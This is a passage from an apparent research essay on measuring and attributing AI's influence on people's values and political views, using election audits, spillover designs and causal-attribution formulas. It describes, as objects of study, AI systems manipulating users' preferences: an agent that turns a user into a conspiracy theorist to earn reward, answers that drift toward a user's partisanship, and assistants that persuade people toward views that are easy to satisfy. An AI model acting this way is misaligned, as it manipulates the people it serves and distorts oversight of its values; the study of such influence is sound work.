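All these comparisons treat exposure as the same for everyone, but two people who use the same chatbot may receive different answers. Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy tested this shortly before the 2026 midterm elections (*What does ChatGPT say about the election?*, 2026). Researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five US states with competitive Senate races. Each user's account sent ChatGPT the same election questions four times, twice with memory of earlier conversations turned on and twice with it off.

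Two AI judges rated the partisan slant of each answer on a seven-point scale, without knowing whether memory was on. ChatGPT gives a slightly different answer every time, so the researchers measured normal variation by comparing two answers with memory off. Answers with and without memory differed by 0.12 SD more than the two memory-off answers did. With memory on, answers also moved 0.10 SD towards the user's own party. The slant was in what the answers emphasised, and only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice openly recommended a candidate.

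The audit's results are preliminary, and it did not measure whether ChatGPT's answers changed anyone's views. But if such answers push Democrats and Republicans in opposite directions, comparing the averages of users and non-users could miss the effect, as with a sycophantic AI. The researchers also supplied the questions, whereas people ordinarily choose their own, so the answers they read probably differ more than those in the audit.

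Non-users may also be exposed to AI. The Princeton report cites surveys in which between 8% and 40% of US adults had used AI for election information, depending on how the question was asked. It also notes that 65% of Americans say they encounter AI summaries in search results at least sometimes. Someone who reads these summaries every day but never opens a chatbot might say in a survey that she doesn't use AI.

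### When users influence non-users

People can also pick up an AI's influence from one another. Suppose users and non-users in a town both average 50 on a 100-point values scale before an AI assistant arrives, and nothing else changes their scores. Afterward, users rise to 54, and non-users rise to 52 entirely because they talk to users. In a similar town without the assistant, the average stays at 50.

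Three effects are at work here:

| Effect | Comparison | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Users and non-users in the town with the assistant | 54 − 52 = 2 |
| Spillover | Non-users there and people in the town without it | 52 − 50 = 2 |
| Total, for users | Users and people in the town without it | 54 − 50 = 4 |

Difference-in-differences between users and non-users gives 4 − 2 = 2 points, half of the total effect on users. If half the town uses the assistant, the town's average has risen by 3 points, and the comparison misses that too. The comparison can also overestimate the effect. If non-users had reacted against the assistant and their average had fallen to 49, it would give 5 points, more than the total effect on users.

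Randomizing whole communities solves this if the communities have little contact with one another. Researchers could give the assistant to some towns and not others, then compare everyone in the first group with everyone in the second. The difference measures the effect on a town's average, including what residents pass on to each other. Adding a lottery within each town, like the one among patients in the medical chatbot trial, would separate the direct effect from the spillover.

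Because neighbours resemble one another, such a study needs many more participants. With m people from each town and a correlation of ρ between the scores of people in the same town, the required number of participants grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

By the sample-size formula used for the year-long trial, detecting an effect of 0.1 SD takes about 1,570 people in each group if they are independent of one another. Comparing whole towns takes about six times as many, assuming 500 people per town and a correlation of only 0.01 between people in the same town. That is about 9,400 people in each group, or 19 towns with the assistant and 19 without.

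The media studies already have part of this advantage. DellaVigna and Kaplan compared whole towns, so their estimate includes anyone who changed their vote after talking to a neighbour who watched Fox News.

### Chatbot words in human speech

Some evidence suggests that AI influences what people say even when no AI is present. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, analysed 824,634 podcast episodes of mostly unscripted conversation. They looked for words that early versions of ChatGPT used unusually often, such as "delve", "boast" and "meticulous". For each word, they built a synthetic control from words that ChatGPT did not use unusually often but whose use had followed a similar path before ChatGPT's launch.

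In science and technology podcasts, "delve" appeared in about 44% more episodes than the synthetic control predicted (95% confidence interval 22% to 63%) 13 to 18 months after ChatGPT's launch. The word later became rarer than predicted. By then it had become known as a sign of AI writing, and newer models used it less. "Boast" and "meticulous" remained more common than predicted. A researcher who measured only "delve", and only in 2026, would have missed the earlier influence or even concluded that ChatGPT makes people use the word less.

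An accompanying experiment shows how such words might spread. Yakura and colleagues had 496 people play a picture game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After a three-minute distraction, participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 3% had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

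We can't tell from the podcasts how much of the change was spillover, because the speakers may have used ChatGPT themselves. In a simulation, Yakura and colleagues show that a widely connected source can spread a word to people who never encounter the source directly, but this only illustrates the possibility. Their synthetic controls have a spillover problem too, since ChatGPT may have changed how often people use the comparison words. A change in word use also doesn't establish a change in values, since a person can start saying "meticulous" without caring any more about order.

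In the Reddit study, comments became slightly less hostile after ChatGPT's launch, including those that Wang and colleagues classified as written by humans. They suggest that polite AI-assisted comments made the whole forum more civil. But they classified comments using an imperfect detector and a fixed cut-off, so some of the "human" comments probably involved AI.

### When almost nobody is unexposed

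The group of non-users is shrinking and becoming less typical. In a US survey reported in Tech Newsday's *Americans are using AI chatbots more than ever, but most remain skeptical*, 49% of people used chatbots, up from 33% two years earlier, and most non-users were 50 or older. Older people's values tend to change less, so older non-users are a poor guide to how younger users would have changed without AI. If the users were like the youngest members of the Dutch panel and the non-users like the oldest, a difference-in-differences analysis over two years would attribute to AI about 0.06 points of change that came from ordinary ageing.

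Earlier records can partly make up for the missing comparison group. Surveys from before ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 show how people's values were already changing, and researchers can project those trends forward. Yakura and colleagues used six years of podcasts from before the launch to check that the words they studied had not started to spread earlier. Projections of values could be badly wrong, however, because people in several countries gave security a higher priority during the pandemic, shortly before the launch.

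Researchers can also compare heavy users with light ones. This works only if more use has a larger effect and the two groups would otherwise have changed in the same way. Suppose light use raises security scores by 0.20 points and heavy use raises them by 0.25. The comparison would find the 0.05-point difference but miss the 0.20-point increase common to both groups. Another reason for caution, from the loneliness panel, is that a change in how someone feels can lead to heavier use.

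Places that receive a particular AI late can still serve as comparisons for a while, as Australia did for Change.org. Their residents will usually have other chatbots already, so the comparison shows the added effect of the new system. The valley could have learned a lot by introducing its assistant in one district a year before the others and surveying residents in all of them throughout.

Once everyone has access, researchers can still pay volunteers to give up AI, as Zhao and colleagues did, but the volunteers still live among people who use it. In the 100-point example, even if giving up the assistant fully reversed its direct effect, a volunteer's score would fall only from 54 to 52, because her neighbours would still pass on its influence.

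## How much of one group's or one person's change to assign to AI

Even a perfect estimate of the assistant's average effect doesn't settle how much of the town's 0.5-point rise to put down to it. For a group, that takes one more step:

AI's part of the shift = share of people exposed × average effect on them

Half the town uses the assistant, so AI's part is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 points, or 20% of the rise. If each group had 200 residents, the confidence interval for the 0.2 would be 0.04 to 0.36 points, and AI's part could be anywhere from 4% to 36%. In a survey of 400 people, the rise itself is uncertain by about 0.07 points either way, but that only moves the 20% to between 18% and 23%.

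### Counting who was exposed

It is possible to count the users of the valley's one assistant, but for a whole country, the best data are often about conversations instead of people. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 US conversations with its chatbot Claude during one week in September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting. Users asked whom or what to vote for in only about 0.01% of the conversations.

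Suppose support for a monthly cash payment rises by 4 percentage points among US adults. A careless analyst might treat 5.75% as the share of adults exposed and use the 21-point effect of one openly persuasive conversation from the eight-week trial by Velez and colleagues. AI would then account for 0.0575 × 21 = 1.2 points, or 30% of the rise. The trial's confidence interval for the effect, 16.9 to 24.9 points, gives a range of 24% to 36%.

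That range is far too narrow, because a share of conversations is not a share of people. Suppose every chatbot user has ten conversations a week. If political conversations are scattered at random among users, the share of users who have at least one in a week is

1 − (1 − 0.0575)¹⁰ ≈ 45%.

If all the political conversations come from people who talk to chatbots about nothing else, only 5.75% of chatbot users have one in a given week. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that about half of US adults use chatbots. Between 3% and 22% of all adults would then have a political conversation with a chatbot in a given week, and AI would account for between 15% of the rise and more than all of it.

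The truth is probably between these extremes. Velez and colleagues assigned some people to hidden persuasion. This group had 92,308 conversations, about 65 per person, and the chatbot brought up basic income in 3.4% of them. It did so at least once with 60% of the group, but would have reached about 89% if those conversations had been scattered at random.

Asking people directly is safer. In October 2026, Van Green found that 8% of US adults were using chatbots for information about that year's elections. Claude's conversations may also be unusual, since only about 4% of US adults told Epoch AI and the polling firm Ipsos in spring 2026 that they had used Claude in the past week.

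The share of conversations counted as political also depends on the category used and the date. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* uses a narrower topic category and finds that politics made up about half a percent of US conversations in April and May 2026, less than a tenth of the broader figure. In states that held primaries in May, the share rose by about a fifth. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that about 10% of conversations on Election Day in November touched on politics. More than 5% were about elections or voting, about ten times the September share for elections.

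The careless analyst also used the wrong effect. The 21 points came from a chatbot that argued for one side, while most people who ask Claude about an election want information. Also, few conversations concern any one policy. On the platform that Velez and colleagues built, immigration came up in 0.3% of conversations and abortion in 0.04%.

Their estimate for hidden persuasion fits everyday use better. Over eight weeks, hidden persuasion shifted the hypothetical vote on a cash payment by 1 percentage point, with an interval from −1.6 to 3.7. This is the effect of being assigned a chatbot with a hidden instruction to persuade, so it already accounts for how seldom the subject came up. The analyst needs only the share of people whose chatbot has such an instruction. If every chatbot in the country had one, that share would be 0.5, and AI would account for 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 points, an eighth of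 the 4-point rise. The interval runs from −0.8 to 1.9 points, so AI might have contributed nothing, or nearly half of the rise.

### Effects that fade or build up

The calculation also depends on when the exposure happened. In the pilot for that trial, roughly 40% of the effect faded every three weeks. Suppose each conversation moves a person by an amount e, and she has one every three weeks. Just after the latest one, the total is

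e × (1 + 0.6 + 0.6² + …) = e / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5e.

If nothing faded, the 17 conversations she has in a year would add up to 17e. If she had only one conversation, nine weeks before the survey, about 0.2e would be left. An analyst who knows the effect of one conversation but not how it fades could therefore overestimate or underestimate the total several-fold. Even 2.5e may be too high, because it assumes that the tenth conversation on a subject moves her as much as the first, and Velez and colleagues saw no sign that the effects build up.

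Because political conversations cluster around elections, their effects have little time to fade before people vote. A values survey the following summer would find much smaller effects.

### When the shares do not add up to 100%

Causes can overlap, but so far we have attributed the rest of the shift to other causes as if each cause added its own amount. Suppose that during the drought, television news covers a nearby town whose taps have run dry. The table gives the security scores that two more residents would have in each situation. Both used the assistant and saw the news, so both went from 4.0 to 5.0.

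| Resident | Neither | Assistant only | News only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugo | 4.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Ines | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

Either the assistant or the news would have been enough to change Hugo's score. He would still score 5.0 if one of them were removed, so each has zero effect on him, and together they account for 0% of a change that certainly happened. Ines moved only because she had both, perhaps because the news frightened her and the assistant then explained that her own street was at risk. If either had been missing, she would have stayed at 4.0, so each accounts for 100% of her change, and the shares add up to 200%. If the town is full of people like Ines, the fishers are right that the rise would not have happened without the AI, and the townspeople are also right that it would not have happened without the drought.

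A Shapley split forces the shares to add up. Lloyd Shapley devised it in 1953 to divide the winnings of a game among players who had cooperated. It introduces the causes one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each cause adds. With two causes,

assistant's share = ½ × (assistant only − neither) + ½ × (both − news only).

For Hugo, AI's share is ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5 points, and for Ines it is ½ × 0 + ½ × 1 = 0.5 points. The news gets the other 0.5 in each case. The method also evenly splits the 0.3 points left over in the case of Elena, who lost her job at the sluice gates. This raises the share for persuasion and information from 0.2 to 0.35 and the share for the lost job from 0.5 to 0.65.

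Calculating the split requires knowing the outcome under every combination of causes. *AutoCF* (2026) does this for floods by simulating all eight combinations of three drivers. The drivers' contributions, some of which can be negative, then add up exactly to the difference between the full flood and the background case. Nobody can rerun the two years in the valley, so the principals there would need something like one trial of the assistant in a place that saw the news and another in a place that didn't.

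Even with perfect data, the split is a convention. The assistant's share is 50% for both Hugo and Ines, although removing the assistant would have altered the outcome only for Ines. The split also depends on how we list the causes. If the television report and a newspaper article would each have been enough to change Hugo, counting them separately cuts the assistant's share from a half to a third, though the assistant did nothing different.

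Other rules divide the same change differently. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024) sets out the Shapley method alongside one that changes the causes in a single order. For Elena, introducing the assistant's messages first and the lost job second assigns 0.2 points to the messages and 0.8 to the job. *Apportioning Causal Responsibility of Two Risk Factors for an Adverse Outcome* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes two blunter rules. Advertisers often give all the credit for a sale to the last advertisement the customer clicked. In a 2011 case, the UK Supreme Court held an employer fully responsible for a claimant's cancer because it had materially increased the risk. Asbestos at work had raised that risk by only about 18% above the risk from asbestos in the general environment. The valley's principals could adopt any of these rules, and more data would not show that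 they had picked the wrong one.

### From the group to one person

The fishers may also want to know why a particular person changed, such as a councillor who came to support a fuller reservoir after months of talking to the assistant. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) treats this as a different kind of problem. A trial measures the effects of causes, meaning what happens to people who get the assistant. Explaining the councillor's change means starting from an effect that has already happened and looking for its causes. Holland made the same distinction in 1986 and thought statistics had more to offer in studying the effects of causes.

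Dawid and Musio illustrate the gap with a lawsuit. More than 3,000 women sued the drug company Pfizer, claiming that its cholesterol drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. They had to show both that Lipitor can cause diabetes and that it had caused theirs. The court found no adequate case that the three lower doses can cause diabetes, but was willing to consider the claim for the highest dose. It examined two women's cases closely and rejected both women's claims that Lipitor had caused their diabetes. When a woman is known to have taken the drug and to have diabetes, the only uncertainty is whether one caused the other.

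The probability of necessity is the chance that a person who was exposed to AI and holds a view would not hold it without that exposure. In *Probabilities of Causation*, Tian and Pearl (2013) worked out how far group data can narrow the range of possible values for this probability.

Suppose 30% of people would support the cash payment without talking to a chatbot, and a persuasive conversation raises this by 21 points. Of every 100 people who have the conversation, 51 then support the payment, but we can't tell which of them would have supported it anyway. They may include all 30 original supporters, plus 21 people the chatbot won over. The probability of necessity for a supporter is then 21/51, or 41%. But the chatbot could instead have put off all 30 and won over 51 of the other 70. Then none of the 51 would have supported the payment without the conversation, and the probability is 100%.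 A trial couldn't distinguish these cases, because support rises by 21 points in both.

In general, if p₁ is the share of people who hold the view with the exposure and p₀ the share without it,

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁ ≤ probability of necessity ≤ min(p₁, 1 − p₀) / p₁.

The lower limit is zero if the effect is negative. The formula assumes no confounding, as in a randomized trial.

| Effect on support | Support with exposure | Lowest probability | Highest probability |
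|---|---|---|---|
| 21 points (one open conversation) | 51% | 41% | 100% |
| 1 point (eight weeks of hidden persuasion) | 31% | 3% | 100% |

Because of sampling error in the trial, the lower limit could be anywhere from 36% to 45% in the first row and from 0% to 11% in the second. The assumed baseline of 30% matters more. If 60% of people would support the payment anyway and the chatbot raises support by 21 points, 81 of every 100 people support it, but the chatbot can have persuaded at most 40 of those 81. The range is then 26% to 49%.

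The 21-point figure is also only a proxy for the effect of a push towards support, because it averages the effects of pushes in both directions. Velez and colleagues found that the open conversation moved supporters of basic income about twice as far as opponents.

### When the lower limit is the answer

The upper limit of 100% holds only if the chatbot drove away every original supporter, which sounds far-fetched. If we assume that the exposure turns nobody against the view, the probability equals the lower limit, which is 41% for the open conversation and 3% for hidden persuasion. Epidemiologists call this assumption "no prevention". It is the monotonicity assumption from the invitation example, applied to people's views instead of their AI use.

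The assumption that an AI moves people in only one direction is fairly safe when the AI always argues for the same side and few people react against being pushed. It is doubtful for an ordinary assistant that gives everyone arguments on both sides, since it can move people in opposite directions, as the one in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment did. Suppose an assistant wins over 15 people in 100 to a view and puts off 14 others who would otherwise have held it. Support rises by 1 point, from 30% to 31%, so the lower limit on the share of supporters who hold the view because of the assistant is 3%. The actual share is 15 of 31, or 48%.

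Tian and Pearl give a partial check on the assumption that the assistant turns nobody against a view, though passing it doesn't prove the assumption. If the assumption holds, support in the real town can't be lower than it would be if nobody had the assistant. If a trial found 40% support without the assistant but only 35% of the town supports the measure, then either the assumption is false or the trial's participants weren't typical of the town.

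Courts have often held someone responsible for a harm when the exposure they caused at least doubled its risk. Without confounding, a doubled risk means the probability of necessity is at least 50%. The open conversation raises support by a factor of 51/30 = 1.7, so it falls short of this threshold. Tian and Pearl call the rule conservative, because the true probability can exceed 50% even when the risk doesn't double.

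Researchers can correct for confounding if the valley has both a trial and an ordinary survey. Suppose half the town uses the assistant, and 60% of users but only 30% of non-users support a fuller reservoir. Applying the formula directly to these figures gives a lower limit of (60 − 30)/60, or 50%. Suppose a trial also shows that 40% of the whole town would support it if nobody had the assistant. Since 30% of non-users support it and the two groups are the same size, 50% of users would support it without the assistant. So only 10 of every 60 supporters among the users, or 17%, hold their view because of the assistant, again assuming that it put nobody off.

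The probability of necessity needs a yes-or-no outcome, so someone has to pick a cut-off for a value measured as a score, such as security. The choice of cut-off changes the result even when the assistant's effect is the same. If scores follow a bell curve with an SD of 0.8 and the assistant raises the average from 4.4 to 4.6, the lower limit on the probability of necessity is 27% for people who score above 5 but only 11% for people who score above 4.

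### Using what is known about the person

*Causes of Effects* (2021) explains that a person's characteristics can narrow the range, provided that the AI didn't change those characteristics. Suppose half of the people in the cash-payment example are on low incomes, and 60% of them support the payment with or without the conversation. Among the better off, nobody would support it without the conversation and 42% do with it. Overall support is still 30% without the conversation and 51% with it. But the probability of necessity is 100% for a well-off supporter and between 0% and 67% for a supporter on a low income. The low-income figure would be 0% if the chatbot turned nobody against the payment. Researchers rarely find groups that differ this sharply, and splitting a trial into many small groups makes each estimate less certain. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams*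 (2026) shows that even incomplete knowledge of how the causes are connected can help narrow the range.

Knowing about a second cause can make the answer harder to interpret. In figures used by Luo and colleagues, lung cancer occurs in 0.12% of workers with no exposure, 0.95% with smoking alone, 0.67% with asbestos alone and 4.51% with both. If neither exposure ever protects anyone, the probability that a worker who had both and developed cancer would not have developed it without smoking is 1 − 0.67/4.51 = 85%. For asbestos it is 79%. The two add up to 164% because most such cancers require both exposures, just as Ines's change required both of its causes. *Assessing Interactive Causes of an Occurred Outcome Due to Two Binary Exposures* (2026) estimates that 71% of these cancers require both.

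Luo and colleagues split the responsibility equally whenever both exposures contributed, which gives smoking 52%, asbestos 46% and the worker's background risk 3%, after rounding. This is the same Shapley split, applied to risks. It assumes that neither exposure affects the other, which probably wouldn't hold in the valley, because news reports about the drought lead people to use the assistant.

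### Logs, timing and testimony

Evidence about the councillor herself can raise or lower the probability estimated from the group data. Starting from the 41% for the open conversation, the odds are 21 to 30, or 0.7. Suppose that people whom an AI has persuaded say so 30% of the time, and people whom it has not persuaded say so 20% of the time. If she says the AI changed her mind, the odds rise by a factor of 30/20 = 1.5, to 1.05, and the probability rises from 41% to 51%. The 30% and 20% are invented, but since people often fail to notice such influence, a general statement like hers probably deserves about this little weight. The details she remembers are more useful. If she can name the argument that convinced her, someone can check whether it came from the assistant.

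Chat logs are most useful for ruling out influence. If the assistant never discussed the reservoir with her, it can't have persuaded her about it directly, though she may have heard its arguments from a neighbour. A log full of persuasive arguments proves only that she was exposed to them. In the hidden-persuasion trial, the 1-point effect becomes about 2 points for the people the chatbot did argue with. If 30% of them, too, would have supported the payment anyway, the lower limit rises from 3% to 6%.

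Logs also contain the user's own words. If the councillor's first message already called for a fuller reservoir, the assistant didn't give her that view, although it may have strengthened it. If she changed her mind the day after a long conversation, the assistant may have influenced her, but so may a morning headline that worried her and led her to open the assistant. Dates can rule out a suspected cause that came after the change, but they seldom establish that an earlier event caused it.

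It helps to know what happened between her use of the assistant and her change of opinion. If the assistant can affect her opinion only by changing what she believes about the water supply, and a survey shows that her belief stayed the same, then the assistant did not change her opinion. *Bounding the Probability of Causation in Mediation Analysis* (Dawid and Musio, 2014) derives limits for this situation, where the exposure works only through a measured intermediate step. *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (2019) adds further cases and notes that, without such information, the simple limits are the best available.

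A resident could also stop using the assistant for a month to see whether the change fades. Ana scored 5.3 in the second survey, when the town's average was 4.5. Regression to the mean alone would bring her next score down to about 4.5 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 4.98, so a fall of 0.3 after a month without the assistant would be no evidence that it caused the change. The rains might also return during that month and affect her score.

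A better version would repeat the test over many months. A coin toss would decide each month whether Ana has the assistant, and she would take a survey at the end of the month. This is a randomized trial on one person, and over enough months the noise would average out. But it can detect only effects that appear when she uses the assistant and fade when she stops, and the effects of X's algorithm apparently persisted after people stopped using it. If Ana's score stays high through every month without the assistant, her concern for security may have nothing to do with AI, or AI may have changed it permanently before the test began.

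## Revising a shared AI's weights when the cause is uncertain

The valley's principals don't have to find out what changed Ana or the councillor, because the weights belong to groups. For a group, a good trial can estimate how much of a shift would not have happened without the assistant, and how wrong that estimate might be. This may be enough to refute a claim that the AI caused all of the shift, or none of it. But the estimate doesn't settle whether the AI's part should count when the principals revise the weights. The assistant may have given one resident accurate rainfall figures and frightened another with exaggerations, and the estimate would include both effects.

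### When an AI can change what people want

In a 2024 paper on changing preferences, Carroll and colleagues studied this problem with a formal model called the dynamic-reward Markov decision process. It extends the Markov decision process, a standard description of an AI that acts step by step. At each step the world is in some state, the AI takes an action, and a reward function scores the result. The AI tries to maximize the expected total score. The reward function is normally fixed, but in the dynamic-reward version it depends on θ, the person's state of mind, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The same action may therefore score well with one version of a person and badly with another. The AI's actions can change θ as well as the world.

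In their main example, an AI can either leave Bob alone or show him conspiracy content. If it shows him the content, he is a conspiracy theorist by the next step. If it then leaves him alone, he goes back to his original state of mind. The two versions of Bob score the AI's actions like this:

| | AI leaves Bob alone | AI shows conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

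No course of action is best by both sets of scores, so the developer has to choose whose scores count. One option is to score each step by Bob's state of mind at that moment:

total = Σₜ R(θₜ, aₜ)

where aₜ is the AI's action at step t and θₜ is Bob's state of mind when the AI takes it. Over ten steps, leaving Bob alone earns 10 × 10 = 100. Showing him the content every time costs 100 at first but then earns 100 nine times, for a total of 800. The AI therefore does best by turning him into a conspiracy theorist, although the original Bob would score the same ten steps at −1,000. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning have roughly this objective, because they count each click when the user makes it.

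Influencing Bob earns the AI more than leaving him alone only if it plans at least three steps ahead. Over two steps, showing him the content earns 0 and leaving him alone earns 20. But shorter planning does not always reduce the incentive to influence users. Clickbait gets attention now and makes users distrust the site later, so a system that ignores the future has more reason to use it.

The developer could instead replace θₜ with θ₀, Bob's state of mind at the start. If he starts as his original self, the AI leaves him alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the scoring starts, the AI keeps him one, and if he recovers, it turns him back into one. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking Bob again from time to time may not help, because as a conspiracy theorist he would ask for more of the same.

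Scoring by initial values can also push people away from those values. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An AI that serves this ambition encourages him to write, and he becomes a poet but hates it. The AI keeps encouraging him because it is still scored by his initial values.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight objectives. The third column shows what each would do with Bob if he starts as his original self.

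| Objective | Whose scores count | Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Shows content | Rewards influence |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | Shows content | Rewards influence even over a single step |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Leaves him alone | Locks in starting values |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the AI | Leaves him alone | Gives up on AI helping people improve their values, and can still cause unwanted influence |
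| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but the AI must not alter how they develop | Leaves him alone | Often allows little except inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Leaves him alone | Makes the AI less capable, and can still favour clickbait |
| Privileged reward | Those of one version, chosen as the correct one | Depends on the choice | Someone has to choose |
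| ParetoUD | Those of every version, none of which may do worse than under inaction | Leaves him alone | Often allows only inaction |

All eight either permit unwanted influence in some situations or are too cautious to be very useful. Carroll and colleagues assumed perfect knowledge of the person's reward functions and how they change, so better measurement would not solve the problem. They expect the model could also describe a group whose combined preferences change, as in the valley.

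### The same numbers can describe welcome influence

Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer can leave her alone or nudge her to exercise. While she is tired, she scores being left alone at 10 and being nudged at −100. Once she has energy, she scores being left alone at −100 and being nudged at 100. Her scores are the same as Bob's, and the AI's actions change her state of mind in the same way they change his.

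Many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone. If they are right, no formula that uses only the scores and how they change can give the right answer in both cases, because those are the same for Diana and Bob. Carroll and colleagues add that even Diana's case is debatable, since she may have good reason not to want the nudge. The AI certainly caused the change in both cases, so proving that an AI caused a change doesn't show that anyone should ignore the change.

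A critic might reply that if Bob's scores are correct, turning him into a conspiracy theorist is best, because he gains more than he loses. Carroll and colleagues answer that this assumes we can add the scores of two different Bobs on one scale. Adding the scores also gives each Bob a reason to exaggerate. The original Bob could lower his score for conspiracy content until the AI stopped showing it, the other Bob could raise his in response, and they would keep changing their scores without end.

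Kanwal and Tran object to ParetoUD because it would often recommend doing nothing. It chooses the default action in four of the five worked examples by Carroll and colleagues. Kanwal and Tran argue that influence is unavoidable and not bad in itself, so developers should govern it. The AI they propose would try to improve a person's well-being within limits, including a limit on how far it may shift her preferences or beliefs. Another limit, reflective endorsement, requires that she not be too dissatisfied afterwards with how things went. This check is weak on its own because it uses the values she holds at the end, so Bob would pass it once he had become a conspiracy theorist.

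One can also ask people in advance which changes to their preferences they would accept. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) argues against preventing all AI-caused changes, because users often consent to them. It proposes that recommenders learn people's meta-preferences, their wishes about how their own preferences should change. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, also distinguish permissible preference change from manipulation. A resident might welcome accurate drought figures from the assistant but object to scare stories.

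### Four rules for one shift

This example is invented, and none of the works above proposes or tests its four rules. The valley has a moral parliament with 100 seats. At the first survey, 30% of residents held the safety-first view, so that view had 30 seats. Two years later, 38% hold it. The principals have agreed not to count support that the assistant produced by persuasion. In a trial, such persuasion accounted for an estimated 2 points of the 8-point rise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 4.

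| Rule | Seats | Error if AI's part is 2 points | Error if it is between 0 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the whole change | 38 | 2 too many | 0 to 4 too many |
| Freeze the old weights | 30 | 6 too few | 4 to 8 too few |
| Accept only the part not assigned to AI | 36 | None | From 2 too few to 2 too many |
| Wait and measure again | 30 for now | 6 too few during the wait | 4 to 8 too few during the wait |

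The principals can err by accepting a change in values that the AI caused, which gives the new view too much weight, or by ignoring a real change of mind, which gives it too little.

Let cᵣ be the cost of each seat ratified by mistake and cᵢ the cost of each seat wrongly ignored. If the uncertainty about AI's part follows a bell curve, the expected costs are approximately

accept everything: 2cᵣ
freeze: 6cᵢ
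accept only the part not assigned to AI: 0.41cᵣ + 0.41cᵢ

The last rule has two terms because the estimate may be too low or too high. Comparing the three sums shows when each rule is cheapest:

- Accepting everything is cheapest if ignoring a seat is more than about 4 times as bad as ratifying one. This might be so if the town would leave the agreement when its residents felt unheard.
- Freezing is cheapest if ratifying a seat is more than about 14 times as bad as ignoring one. The fishers might argue this if one dry summer could wipe out the fish.
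- Between these limits, it is cheapest to accept only the part not assigned to AI.

The principals could also deduct some number of seats other than 2. The cheapest deduction is the number d for which

chance that AI's part is below d = cᵣ / (cᵣ + cᵢ).

If ratifying is 3 times as bad as ignoring, that chance is 75% and d is 2.7 seats. If it is 99 times as bad, d is still only 4.4, so the view gets 33.6 seats instead of 30. Freezing therefore makes little sense for principals who trust the estimate and can deduct any amount.

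They may have good reason not to trust it. The interval accounts only for chance error, and an estimate from comparing users with non-users can be several times too large, as it was for the four residents. But freezing the weights has its own problem because, according to *The Specification Trap* (2025), any fixed encoding of values will fit badly in situations that the AI's own operation creates. The valley's old weights date from when Elena opened the gates by hand.

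The rules also resemble some of the eight objectives. Accepting everything is like scoring an AI by people's current values. If developers train the valley's AI to satisfy the parliament over many years, it can score higher by persuading people to adopt whichever view is easiest to satisfy. Freezing locks in the values from the first survey, including any that an earlier AI had influenced. Deducting AI's part follows the idea of natural preference shifts, and it doesn't count residents' changes of mind after a good argument from the assistant, unless the principals exempt such changes.

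While the principals wait, the view keeps its old 30 seats. Suppose weights normally last two years and the principals wait one year. Even if the new measurement revealed AI's part exactly, waiting would do less harm than deducting 2 seats immediately only if ratifying were more than about 6 times as bad as ignoring. They could instead adopt 36 seats provisionally and correct them after the next measurement. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) describes a proposal by Klassen and colleagues to judge each party's satisfaction over a whole course of decisions. Following that idea, the valley could compensate the fishers later if 36 turned out to be too many.

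A second survey would show whether the shift had lasted, but not what caused it. AI influence may not fade during the wait, especially if people keep using the assistant. Teng and colleagues found shifts after two weeks in their chatbot experiment, whereas they say the effects of conforming to other people typically fade within about three days. Regression to the mean could explain much of the two-week result, but the algorithmic feed on X also seems to have had effects that lasted after people stopped using it.

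### Who gains from blaming the AI

Once the principals deduct AI's part, the safety-first side loses a seat for every point they attribute to AI, so the fishers gain from a high estimate and the townspeople from a low one. Each side can choose a baseline that suits it without lying, just as the AI's effect on Ana ranged from −0.2 to 1.0 points depending on the comparison. This reasoning is about an invented valley, and none of the studies described here tested how principals behave when their weights depend on such an estimate.

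The principals could reduce this temptation by applying the rule in both directions. If the assistant had lowered support for the safety-first view by 2 points, the same rule would give that view 40 seats. Fishers who accept the rule before anyone knows the result can't be sure it will help them.

Other rules create different incentives. If the principals accept every change, people gain by getting the assistant to promote their own views, not by arguing about causes. If suspicion of AI influence is enough to freeze the weights, the fishers benefit from keeping the cause uncertain and may oppose the trial that could settle it. Under any rule that uses surveys, residents can exaggerate their answers, as the two Bobs would.

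The developer has interests too, and it may control both the AI and the evidence about it. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) warns that a few developers could nudge the values of whole populations, and says there is no established framework for governing this kind of influence.

Developers can produce useful evidence about their own systems. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, looking for ones that might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Sharma and McCain worked for Claude's developer, Anthropic, at the time, yet several of the findings were unflattering. Severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common severe type, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In separate feedback data, users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or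 severe potential for distortion, so user approval is a poor test of whether influence is harmless.

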